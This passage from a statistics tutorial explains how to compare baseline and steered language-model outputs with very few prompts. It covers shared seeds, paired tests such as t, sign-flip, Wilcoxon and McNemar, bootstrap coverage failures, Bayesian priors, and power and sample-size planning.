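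### Shared random seeds

A researcher can also share some of the randomness between the two conditions. A model picks each token using random numbers, and a *seed* fixes the sequence of those numbers. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give two models the same random numbers at each step. Their sampler adds a random number to each candidate token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. Two models with nearly the same probabilities will then usually choose the same token, so neither benefits from luckier draws.

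Sharing the random numbers leaves each model's average score unchanged but lowers the variance of the difference by twice the covariance it creates between the two scores. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions, they needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference with the same accuracy. The saving reached 75% for sufficiently similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones.

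Wang is more skeptical and calls a fixed seed brittle, because it removes the randomness only for exactly the same model. A steered model is a favorable case for shared seeds, since it has the same vocabulary as the baseline and, at low strengths, similar probabilities. If shared seeds gave the random parts of the two scores a correlation of 0.5, the standard error in the example would fall from 0.51 to about 0.43. At high strengths the benefit would probably vanish. It may also fade in long answers, because the two versions continue different texts after the first different token. However, Corvelo Benz and colleagues report similar results on mathematics and programming problems. Sharing seeds takes no extra computation, so it is worth doing wherever the software allows it. Each of the $K$ answers to a prompt still needs its own seed.

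### Showing the judge both answers at once

The judge can also read the baseline and steered answers together and say which shows more of the behavior, instead of scoring each separately. This might reveal shifts too small to change a whole-point score, but the advantage is uncertain. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that the advantage of comparing papers side by side disappeared after recalibration, because it came from where the scores fell on the scale, not from a better ordering of the papers.

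In side-by-side judging, judges also tend to favor an answer because of where it appears. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes this position bias as well known. If the steered answer always comes second, a preference for the second answer looks the same as an effect of steering. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes most of the bias, but takes twice as many judgments.

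Comparing the two answers to each item produces a count of wins, losses and ties, which gives no effect size in points. The count also depends on whether the two answers share random numbers. Suppose an answer either shows the behavior or does not, and steering raises the chance that it does from 40% to 50%. If the answers are sampled independently, the steered version wins 30% of comparisons and loses 20%. If they share random numbers, it wins 10% and loses none. The win rate falls by two-thirds even though the model is the same. Wins minus losses is 10% of comparisons in both cases, so it is the safer number to report.

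### Pass/fail scores

When each item is scored right or wrong, every paired difference is +1, 0 or −1. *McNemar's test* uses only the items whose scores differ between the two conditions. If neither condition is better, each of these items is equally likely to favor either condition.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items. Both methods are right on 7 and both wrong on 4. The new method fixes 8 of the old one's errors and breaks 1 item that the old one got right. The p-value is the chance that nine coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, which is 20/512, or about 0.039. With many disagreements, researchers often use an approximation, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) states as

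$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of disagreements in each direction. Here it gives 4.0 and a p-value of about 0.046.

The items on which the methods agree affect the size of the difference but not the p-value. A net gain of seven correct answers is 35 percentage points on 20 items and 0.35 points on 2,000.

Two models may disagree on few items even when a test is large. Kotawala compared gemma-7b and Llama-3-8B on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and the models disagreed on only 544. The split was 295 to 249, which gives a p-value of 0.054 with the exact test and 0.049 with an approximate one. On small tests, even a large gap can come from a few items. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) reports a gap of 14.3 percentage points between two models with a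 p-value of 0.39. Twelve disagreements split 8 to 4 would give that p-value. With five or fewer disagreements, no split can give a p-value below 0.05 on the exact test.

In the steering example, suppose the researcher counts a score of 6 or more as a pass. The pass rate rises from 40% to 60%, but only because prompt 1 changes from a fail to a pass.

### Why overlapping error bars mislead

Charts often show each condition's mean with its own error bar, and readers check whether the bars overlap. In the example, bars of one standard error extend from 4.3 to 5.7 for the baseline and from 4.5 to 6.3 for the steered model. The bars overlap heavily, and a reader who concludes from this that +0.4 is weak evidence would be right in this case.

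Suppose steering had left prompt 1 unchanged and raised each of the other four by one point. The steered mean would be 5.8, with a bar from 5.0 to 6.6, which still overlaps the baseline's. Yet the mean difference of 0.8 would be four times its standard error of 0.2. The width of each bar mostly reflects how much the prompts differ from one another, but the researcher wants to know how consistently the score changes on the same prompt.

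Checking whether error bars overlap also adds the two standard errors together. In the original example they sum to 1.63, while the standard error of the difference is 1.17 by the unpaired formula and 0.51 by the paired one. The check can also be too lenient. When two independent means have equal standard errors, one-standard-error bars separate at a gap of 2 standard errors, but a significant difference in a large sample requires about 2.8.

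Readers cannot repair such a chart unless they also know the correlation, which is why Miller recommends publishing it. The paired standard error is then

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A SE_B}$$

Giving the difference its own interval is simpler. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), which compares ways of building steering vectors, reports a difference in steering success of 0.198 for one comparison in a Llama model, with a paired interval from 0.147 to 0.249.

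## What can five paired differences show?

The five paired differences in the example are +2, +1, 0, 0 and −1. Their mean is +0.4 with a standard error of 0.51. Several significance tests can turn this into a p-value, and on large benchmarks the choice between them rarely matters. Kotawala applied four tests to seven close comparisons between models, and all four agreed on six. But with five items, one test can give a clearly significant result when another could not give one for any set of scores.

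### The paired t-test

The t-test divides the mean difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.4}{0.51} \approx 0.78$$

To turn $t$ into a p-value, researchers use the normal distribution (the bell curve) for large samples and Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails, for small ones. Its shape depends on the *degrees of freedom*, which equal $n - 1$ for paired differences, or 4 here. This gives a p-value of about 0.48. If steering had no average effect at this cell, nearly half of all sets of five prompts would give a result at least this extreme.

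The 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, where 2.78 comes from the t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. It runs from −1.0 to +1.8.

A t-test can be used on five items because it was developed for small samples. William Sealy Gosset published it in 1908, under the name Student, in *The Probable Error of a Mean*. He explains that a very large number of experiments may give precise information about a mean, but that a small sample leaves two sources of uncertainty. The sample mean differs from the population mean by chance, and the sample is too small to show how the individual values are distributed. Zabell (2008), in *On Student's 1908 Article "The Probable Error of a Mean"*, describes Student's result as the first in a series of exact methods for small samples.

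The fatter tails are needed because the researcher must estimate $\sigma_d$ from the same five differences. Even if the differences follow a normal distribution, $s_d$ is less than half of $\sigma_d$ in about 9% of samples of five. The standard error is then much too small, so an ordinary chance difference looks large.

The large-sample multiplier of 1.96 does not account for this. Using it here would give an interval from −0.6 to +1.4. If a researcher used it for many five-item cells where steering had no average effect, about 12% of her intervals would exclude zero instead of the intended 5%, even with normally distributed data. With 30 items, the correct multiplier is 2.05, and using 1.96 raises the false-positive rate by only about one percentage point.

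A paired t-test is a one-sample t-test on the differences. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, tested the one-sample version by simulation, with 100,000 samples per condition. With normal data and no true effect, it gave false positives 4.9% of the time with two values and 5.0% with three or five. With five values, it detected a true effect of one standard deviation 40% of the time and an effect of two standard deviations 91% of the time. De Winter sees no objection in principle to a t-test on as few as two values, but warns that findings from such small samples deserve less trust.

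The test is less reliable when the data are skewed. With values from a distribution with a long right tail, de Winter's one-sample test gave 15.3% false positives with three values and 13.9% with 15, so a few more items would not have fixed the problem.

Steering can produce skewed differences if the vector does little on most prompts and a lot on a few. In an extreme case, suppose it lowers the score by one point on five prompts in six and raises it by five points on the sixth. The average effect is zero. But about 40% of sets of five prompts would contain none that improve, so all five differences would be −1. The sample standard deviation would then be zero and $t$ would be infinite. The researcher would conclude with apparent certainty that steering lowers the score.

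Sidney Siegel, whose 1956 textbook de Winter discusses, argued against using the t-test on very small samples because it assumes a normal population, and nobody can check that assumption with a handful of values. The guidelines for *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluating language models, recommend the paired t-test for more than 30 items. The framework also uses a formal check of normality to help choose a test, but with five differences such a check would miss most departures from normality.

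### Reversing the signs

The *sign-flip test*, a kind of permutation test, does not require the differences to be normally distributed. If steering has no effect on the scores, the steered and baseline scores on each prompt were equally likely to come out swapped, which would reverse the sign of their difference. The researcher lists every combination of reversals and counts how many give a mean difference at least as far from zero as the one she observed.

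The two zeros in the example stay at zero whatever their sign, so only the differences of size 2, 1 and 1 matter. There are eight combinations:

| Signed differences | Mean over five prompts |
|---|---|
| +2, +1, +1 | +0.8 |
| +2, +1, −1 (observed) | +0.4 |
| +2, −1, +1 | +0.4 |
| +2, −1, −1 | 0 |
| −2, +1, +1 | 0 |
| −2, +1, −1 | −0.4 |
| −2, −1, +1 | −0.4 |
| −2, −1, −1 | −0.8 |

Six of the eight means are at least 0.4 from zero, so the p-value is 6/8, or 0.75. This is higher than the 0.48 from the t-test, mainly because so few means are possible that four of the eight combinations tie with the observed one.

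With more items, there are too many sign combinations to list, so researchers take a random selection. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading answers against a list of criteria, applies the test to two research assistants that answered the same 65 questions. Sixty-five differences have about 37 billion billion sign combinations, and the analysis uses 9,999 random ones. The test does not assume normality, but its result still depends on which model judges the answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the mean difference was 0.073 and the p-value was 0.003. With Gemini 3 Flash, they were 0.039 and 0.219.

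The sign-flip test assumes that positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely, which is a stronger condition than a mean of zero. If the vector lowers most scores slightly and raises a few a lot, the mean can be zero while the condition fails. In the extreme case above, about a third of all sets of six prompts would show six differences of −1, and each of those sets would be significant under the sign-flip test.

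### The smallest possible p-value

If all $n$ differences are positive, reversing every sign gives a mean equally far from zero on the other side. No other combination is as extreme, so the p-value is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

The smallest p-value a two-sided sign-flip test can give is 0.0625 with five differences and 0.031 with six. A test on five prompts therefore cannot reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, even if steering raises every answer from 1 to 10.

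Zeros make this worse because they add no new combinations, so $n$ in the formula counts only the non-zero differences. The example has three, so its p-value could not have been below 0.25 even if prompt 5's score had risen instead of falling. Whole-point scores produce many zeros. Averaging several answers per prompt makes zeros rarer, but the p-value for five prompts still cannot fall below 0.0625.

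The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* has the same limit. It ranks the non-zero differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. In the example, the difference of 2 has rank 3, and the two differences of size 1 share ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5. The positive ranks add up to 4.5 out of a possible 6. The researcher compares this total with the totals from the same eight sign combinations, and the p-value is again 0.75. The *sign test* counts only how many differences are positive and how many are negative. Two rises and one fall are as even a split as three differences allow, so its p-value is 1.

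Siegel advised switching to a test of this kind when samples are very small. With five prompts, however, such a test cannot give a significant result at the usual threshold of 0.05. *Spark-LLM-Eval* recommends permutation tests at any sample size for complex metrics. They do control false positives at $n = 5$, but only because they never produce a positive at that threshold.

Some programs can report p-values below the limit because they switch to a normal approximation for the Wilcoxon test when several differences have the same size. For five differences of +1, this approximation gives a p-value of 0.025 without a continuity correction, while the exact value is 0.0625. A two-sided Wilcoxon p-value below 0.0625 from five prompts is a sign that the program used an approximation.

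A one-sided test, which counts only increases as evidence, halves the smallest possible p-value to 0.031 for five non-zero differences. This is legitimate if the researcher chose the direction before seeing any scores. In the example, the one-sided p-value is 3/8, so the result is still not significant.

### When five items are enough

The t-test has no such limit, because it also uses the spread of the differences. In the previous section's example, steering left prompt 1 unchanged and raised each of the other four by one point. The mean difference is 0.8, $t$ is 4.0 and the t-test's p-value is 0.016. The sign-flip test on the same data gives a p-value of 2/16, or 0.125.

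The t-test gives a smaller p-value because it assumes that the differences are normally distributed. Under that assumption, if five differences lie this close together, large negative differences must be rare. But whole-point scores can lie close together just because the judge rounds them, so the p-value of 0.016 overstates the evidence here. If prompt 1 had also gained a point, $s_d$ would be zero and $t$ would be infinite, even though five one-point gains can't prove anything with certainty.

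Five pairs can be enough to detect a large effect. Suppose the five steered scores were 8, 9, 9, 10 and 8, against the baseline's 4, 6, 5, 7 and 3. The mean difference is 3.8, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 4.8 and a p-value of about 0.0005. The sign-flip test still gives 0.0625, but the t-test better reflects the strength of the evidence here.

The limits of the scale help explain why, since a prompt with a baseline score of 5 can lose at most four points. If prompts in the population average about 5 at baseline, a true mean effect of zero would require the scores of nearly half of them to fall to 1, to offset gains of about 3.8 on the rest. A random sample of five would include none of the prompts whose scores fell less than 4% of the time. This argument is rough, but it doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, and it agrees with what anyone reading the ten answers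 would probably think.

Five prompts can reveal an effect several times larger than its variation between prompts, but the effects researchers argue about in a sweep are usually much smaller.

### Why the bootstrap fails on small samples

The *bootstrap* is a popular way to get an interval without assuming a normal distribution. A program draws five differences at random from the observed five, with repeats allowed, and records their mean. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the means form the interval.

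In the example, the bootstrap interval runs from −0.4 to about +1.4, roughly a third narrower than the t-interval. This extra precision is false because the bootstrap treats the five observed differences as the whole population, so it cannot allow for prompts more extreme than those in the sample. It also has no equivalent of the larger multiplier in the t-test. If all five differences have the same sign, every resample's mean has that sign too, and the interval excludes zero. When steering does nothing, five non-zero differences will all share a sign 6.25% of the time, so this pattern alone would give too many false positives.

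Arawjo measured the problem in simulations of comparisons with fewer than 100 items, the same work that examined bias in judges. He generated paired scores of three types (pass/fail, continuous scores from 0 to 1, and ratings from 1 to 5) from a wide range of distributions, including skewed ones and ones with two peaks. For each method he then counted how often a 95% interval contained the true difference, which is its *coverage*. He repeated the exercise by drawing small samples from real benchmark results. These are some of the simulated results for 15 items:

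| Method | Coverage, ratings from 1 to 5 | Coverage, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap (the version described above) | 91.3% | 62.9% |
| BCa bootstrap (a version with corrections for bias and skew) | 89.3% | 55.1% |
| Paired t-interval | 94.2% | |
| Normal-inverse-gamma (a Bayesian interval) | 95.3% | |
| Bonett–Price (designed for paired pass/fail scores) | | 99.2% |

The bootstrap does worst on pass/fail scores because two versions often disagree on only a few items, or on none. If they disagree on none, every resample has a mean difference of zero and the interval has no width. Even with 100 items, none of the bootstrap methods that Arawjo tried reached 95% coverage on paired pass/fail scores. One method, which adds a little random noise to each resample, worked on ratings and continuous scores, but its intervals were wider than necessary.

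The failure also appears outside simulations. Arawjo scored eight prompts for sorting customer-support tickets on a set of 120, then repeatedly drew 20 tickets at random and treated them as the whole test. The percentile bootstrap interval for the difference between two prompts contained the true difference in 88% of draws, and the BCa interval contained it in 82%. When two prompts were truly tied, the BCa interval still indicated a difference 12% of the time. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

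### Which methods hold up

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) is the most direct criticism of the usual large-sample formula. The formula's multiplier of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the mean of many independent values approximately follows a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. The paper compares the coverage of several kinds of interval on 80,000 simulated small tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, all scored right or wrong.

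Intervals from the central limit theorem were too narrow. For a single model's accuracy, the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests. The formula fails most visibly when a model passes or fails every question. If a model passes all five of its questions, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%. The *Wilson interval*, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from about 57% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand runs from about 54% to 99.6%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of these for a single model.

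For two models that answer the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that also estimates the correlation between the models' scores. Its coverage was about the same as that of the paired formula based on the central limit theorem when the models were equally good, and it was more reliable when one model was clearly better.

Arawjo tested the same Bayesian method and prefers the Bonett–Price interval for paired pass/fail scores. Both methods' intervals contained the true difference more than 95% of the time on average. In their worst simulated conditions, coverage fell to 91.7% for Bonett–Price and 89.0% for the Bayesian method. Bonett–Price produced about half as many false positives (1.2% against 2.3%) but detected fewer true differences (20% against 24%).

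Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups judged the methods. In their main simulations, Bowyer and colleagues averaged coverage over true accuracies drawn from the same distribution that their Bayesian method assumes, so its intervals have the right average coverage by construction. When they tried other distributions, the method generally did no worse than the central limit theorem. Arawjo gave more weight to the worst case and included tests on which nearly all disagreements between the models favor one of them. For a researcher with 20 or 30 pass/fail items, either method is much better than the bootstrap.

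Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo also reach different conclusions about the t-interval, but they tested it on different data. Bowyer and colleagues found that when two models answered separate sets of right-or-wrong questions, the t-interval covered the true difference more often than the large-sample formula did. They still rejected it because it could be more than 100 percentage points wide on the smallest tests. In Arawjo's simulations, the paired t-interval had close to its intended coverage on ratings from 1 to 5. This result is more relevant to a judge's ratings from 1 to 10, because Bowyer and colleagues didn't simulate graded scores.

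For p-values on ratings and continuous scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test. On 20 rated items with no true difference, it gave false positives 4.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the t-test, 2.2% for the permutation test and 1.9% for the sign test. In simulations where the ratings truly differed, the t-test detected the difference 49% of the time and Wilcoxon 47%. The two tests performed similarly, and he chose Wilcoxon because it is slightly more cautious on small samples and doesn't assume a normal distribution.

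None of this extends to five items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. He describes the cutoff as only loosely based on his simulations, in which controlling false positives while still detecting real effects was hardest at 15 items. Bowyer and colleagues went down to three questions, but only for right-or-wrong scores. For five judge ratings, the best available evidence is de Winter's. The t-interval has the right coverage if the differences are roughly normal, but five differences are too few to tell whether they are.

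### Likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* shows whether a real effect would explain the data better than no effect does, which a p-value does not show. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other.

If the differences follow a normal distribution with an unknown spread, the ratio for the best-fitting effect against zero is

$$\left(\frac{\sum d_i^2}{\sum (d_i - \bar{d})^2}\right)^{n/2} = \left(\frac{6}{5.2}\right)^{5/2} \approx 1.4$$

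A true effect of +0.4 therefore makes these five differences only 1.4 times as probable as no effect does. No effect size chosen in advance could have given a higher ratio, because +0.4 is the value that fits the data best. Someone who began with even odds between no effect and an effect of exactly +0.4 would end up 59% confident in the effect. For the five large gains in the earlier example, the same formula gives a ratio of about 3,700.

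The formula can also compare other values. An effect of +0.8 explains the data as well as zero does, because the two are equally far from the observed mean. Zero explains the data about 1.5 times as well as an effect of +1.

### Bayesian analysis and its priors

Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the researcher believed about the effect before she saw the data. The result is the *posterior*, which describes what she should believe afterwards. Unlike a p-value, the posterior gives the probability that steering raises the score, however many items there are.

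With five items, however, the answer depends heavily on the prior. A skeptic might think most cells in a sweep do almost nothing, and use a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A colleague who has seen similar vectors work might center hers on +1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows what each should conclude from the example, and the result for a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible. All three calculations allow for the uncertainty in $\sigma_d$.

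| Prior | Posterior mean | 95% interval | Probability that the effect is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.4 | −1.0 to +1.8 | 76% |
| Skeptical | +0.1 | −0.4 to +0.6 | 66% |
| Hopeful | +0.7 | 0.0 to +1.5 | 98% |

The flat prior reproduces the interval from the t-test. The skeptic's probability of a positive effect rises only from 50% to 66%. The hopeful colleague ends at 98%, but her prior already gave a 98% chance of a positive effect, so the data only lowered her estimate of its size. If she reported the 98% without the prior, readers would think it came from the five prompts.

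The two estimates would be closer with more data. With 100 prompts and the same mean and standard deviation, the skeptic's estimate would be about +0.35 and the hopeful colleague's about +0.43.

Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors so that the intervals depend only on the test results. They note that a more informative prior can make the intervals narrower, but the information to justify one is usually unavailable or unreliable. Even a weak prior has some influence in a small sample. In the normal-inverse-gamma interval that Arawjo recommends for paired ratings, the prior counts as much as one additional item when estimating the mean, so it has a sixteenth of the total weight with 15 items and a sixth with five.

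### Why a non-significant result does not show that steering has no effect

None of the tests on the example comes close to significance, but the data do not show that steering at this cell is ineffective. The confidence interval includes both a gain of 1.8 points, which would be a large success on a scale of 1 to 10, and a loss of a full point, which would be a reason to abandon the vector. With only five prompts, the experiment also has little power to detect a modest effect.

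The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* illustrates this with simulated samples from two populations, one with no effect and one with a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, close to the observed effect of 0.35 in the example. With samples of 10 or 20, the means from the two populations overlap considerably, so a single mean could easily have come from either. With samples of 320, they hardly overlap.

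The researcher can claim that steering has no important effect only if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. If she would ignore any shift smaller than half a point, the whole interval has to lie between −0.5 and +0.5. The interval in the example is 2.8 points wide, so it would not fit in that range even if the observed difference had been zero.

The same mistake can distort comparisons between cells. Suppose the original cell has a p-value of 0.48, and a second cell, with the four one-point gains described earlier, has a p-value of 0.016. Only the second result is significant, but this doesn't show that the second cell is better. Subtracting one cell's score from the other's on each prompt gives differences of −2, 0, +1, +1 and +2. Their mean is +0.4 and a t-test gives a p-value of 0.59, so the five prompts provide almost no evidence that either cell is better.

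## How many items does a difference of a given size need?

Before generating any answers, the researcher could have predicted that five prompts would give such a wide confidence interval. The number of prompts she needs depends on how much the effect varies between prompts ($\sigma_d$), the size of the true difference she wants to detect ($\delta$), and how often she is willing to miss it.

### The sample-size formula

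Suppose steering raises the true mean score by $\delta$. If we repeated the experiment many times with $n$ prompts each, the observed mean differences would form a bell curve centered on $\delta$ with standard deviation $\sigma_d/\sqrt{n}$, the standard error.

In a large sample, a result is significant at the 5% level if the observed mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The usual target for power is 80%, so she wants 80% of the bell curve to lie beyond that cutoff. In any bell curve, 80% of the values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the center. The center therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff:

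$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{\sigma_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2} \approx 7.85\left(\frac{\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma_d = 1.14$, detecting a true difference of 0.4 points takes 64 prompts, and detecting 0.2 points takes 256. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84, and detecting 0.4 points takes 86 prompts instead of 64.

Halving the difference quadruples the number of prompts needed, because the standard error has to halve too and it shrinks only with the square root of $n$. Detecting a tenth of a point would take more than 1,000 prompts.

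The t-test's larger multiplier adds about two prompts to most sample sizes, which matters only when $n$ is small. The table gives the numbers for 80% power, with the differences converted to points using the example's $\sigma_d$:

| $\delta/\sigma_d$ | Difference in the example (points) | $n$ from the formula | $n$ for a t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 785 | 787 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 197 | 199 |
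| 0.351 | 0.40 | 64 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 32 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 13 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 1.14 | 8 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.71 | 4 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 2.28 | 2 | 5 |

With 66 prompts in every cell, the sweep would need 7,260 steered answers instead of 550. That would give 80% power in a cell the researcher had chosen in advance. Testing all 110 cells requires a stricter threshold and therefore more prompts per cell.

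### Choosing the difference to look for

The most common advice is to set $\delta$ to the smallest difference that would matter in practice. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating in advance how many cases a study needs to detect a clinically important difference. It also notes that for many measures, researchers are still working out what counts as an acceptable result. Nobody has established how many points on a judge's scale make a steering vector useful, either.

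Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, warn against basing the sample size on the difference found in a small first experiment. Preliminary results usually come from small samples, and researchers tend to follow up the ones that look interesting, which are more likely to be overestimates. Gelman and Carlin are also wary of the usual advice to plan for the smallest difference that would matter, because that difference may still be larger than the true effect. They recommend considering a range of plausible effects based on outside evidence, such as earlier studies of similar interventions.

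So the researcher should not plan for a true effect of 0.4 just because her five prompts happened to give +0.4. Here, 0.4 is an assumed true effect.

### Several answers per item

Miller's version of the formula allows for several answers to each item:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the between-item variance that an earlier section called $\sigma_b^2$, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the within-item variances under the two conditions.

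In the steering example, the assumed variance was 0.58 between prompts and 0.72 within them. Four answers per prompt under each condition would cut the number of prompts needed from 64 to 38, but raise the number of steered answers per cell from 64 to 152. Even unlimited answers per prompt would still require 29 prompts.

Miller considers two models whose accuracies differ by three percentage points. He assumes that the scores have no randomness within questions and that $\omega^2$ is 1/9, finds that the test needs 969 questions, and so suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. The 1/9 comes from the apparent slip described in an earlier section. The corrected value of 1/12 gives 727 questions, so the advice changes little.

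He also turns the formula around to find the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would detect with 80% power. For 198 questions scored right or wrong, he finds that going from one answer per question to ten lowers it from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. (With 1/12, the figures are 12.9 and 6.8.)

### Pass/fail scores

When both models answer the same questions and the scores are right or wrong, the required number depends on how often the models disagree. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives the formula

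$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $q$ is the share of items on which one model is right and the other wrong. Detecting a two-point difference takes 4,904 items if the models disagree on a quarter of them, but only 1,372 if they disagree on 7%. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the researcher would need 6,039 for each, assuming accuracies of 80% and 82%.

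When two models each answer about half the questions correctly and are tested on separate sets of questions, the minimum detectable difference is 15 percentage points on a benchmark the size of HumanEval (164 problems) and 33 points on a 30-problem mathematics competition. Pairing the models' results on the same questions lowers these figures, but not nearly enough to make one-point gaps detectable.

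*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does a similar calculation for how often a safety judge changes its verdict. Random variation alone produces a baseline rate of 5%. Detecting an increase of five percentage points takes about 185 items, and detecting an increase of three points takes 477.

### What five items can detect

With five items, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of $1.25\sigma_d$, but the t-test raises this to about $1.7\sigma_d$, or 1.9 points in the example. Steering would have to raise the average score from 5 to nearly 7 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

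If the true effect is 0.4, five prompts give about 9% power. A vector with no effect would give a significant result 5% of the time, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two cases. Twenty prompts would raise the power to about a third.

Researchers sometimes calculate power after an experiment, using the observed effect as the true one, to explain why a result was not significant. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) advises against this because the result is only a transformation of the p-value. A high p-value always gives low power when calculated this way, so the calculation adds no evidence about whether the effect is real.

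### Errors of sign and magnitude

Low power also makes significant results misleading. In the example, the standard error is 0.51, so an observed mean must be at least $2.78 \times 0.51 \approx 1.4$ points from zero to be significant. If the true effect is 0.4, any significant result with that standard error is either more than three times the true effect or in the wrong direction.

Gelman and Carlin propose two measures of this problem. The *Type S* (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant result has the wrong sign. The *exaggeration ratio*, or expected *Type M* (magnitude) error, is the average size of a significant result divided by the true effect. Their method requires an assumed true effect, the standard error and the degrees of freedom. For the example, it gives a Type S error rate of 17% and an exaggeration ratio of about 5.

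Their method holds the standard error fixed at 0.51. A researcher repeating the experiment would estimate it again from each new set of prompts, and some sets would be significant only because their five differences happened to be close together. Allowing for this, the average size of significant results would be 1.1 points, nearly three times the true effect, and about 5% of them would have the wrong sign. A researcher who tried many vectors like this one and reported only the significant results would still publish effects that mostly shrink on replication.

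Both errors largely disappear when power is high. At 80% power, reached here with 66 prompts, wrong signs are extremely rare and the exaggeration ratio is 1.12, so the average significant result would be about 0.45. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and wrong signs when it falls below 10%.

A large sample does not prevent these errors if the effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents (p = 0.015). Other research on birth ratios suggests that any true difference is well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a survey of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average.

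In *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016), Gelman recommends these measures to other researchers but says he would not typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarize data by statistical significance. The underlying problem exists even without significance tests, because anyone who pays attention only to large observed differences will see exaggerated ones.

### A pilot of five items barely measures the variation

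The sample-size formula needs a value for $\sigma_d$. A *pilot*, a small trial run before the main experiment, can provide one, but an estimate from only five prompts is very imprecise. If the differences are normally distributed, the 95% interval for $\sigma_d$ runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed $s_d$, or from 0.68 to 3.3 points in the example.

Because $n$ depends on the square of $\sigma_d$, the required number of prompts is uncertain by a factor of about 23. To detect a difference of 0.4, the researcher might need anywhere from 23 to 527 prompts. If she uses 64 and the true $\sigma_d$ is twice her estimate, her power is under 30% instead of 80%. A pilot of 30 prompts reduces this uncertainty to a factor of about 2.8, but a pilot that size is about half as large as the planned experiment.

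A cheaper solution is to pool the estimates from earlier runs. She should average the variances, not the standard deviations, and give each run a weight equal to its number of prompts minus one:

$$s_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \frac{\sum_j (n_j - 1)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j (n_j - 1)}$$

Ten earlier runs with five different prompts each would reduce the uncertainty in $n$ to a factor of about 2.4. The runs should use the same scale and judge, and vectors of similar strength, because strong steering can change $\sigma_d$. Pooling the 110 cells of one sweep helps much less than pooling 110 independent runs would, because the cells all use the same five prompts and baseline answers, and an unusual set of prompts affects every cell.

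Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation when the differences may not be normally distributed. The researcher generates artificial scores with an assumed effect, runs the planned test on them, and repeats this thousands of times. The estimated power is the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction. She can also simulate whole-point scores, or a vector that has no effect on most prompts and a large effect on a few, to see how much these assumptions change the estimated power.

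### Planning for precision

Instead of choosing a difference to detect, the researcher can decide how precise she wants the estimate to be. For a 95% interval of plus or minus $w$ points, she needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma_d}{w}\right)^2$$

In the example, an interval of ±0.4 points requires about 32 prompts and one of ±0.2 about 125, plus two or so for the t-test. This approach suits a researcher who wants to know how large the effect is, not just whether it exists. But a sample sized for ±0.4 has only about 50% power to detect a true effect of 0.4, because half of the observed means will fall below 0.4.

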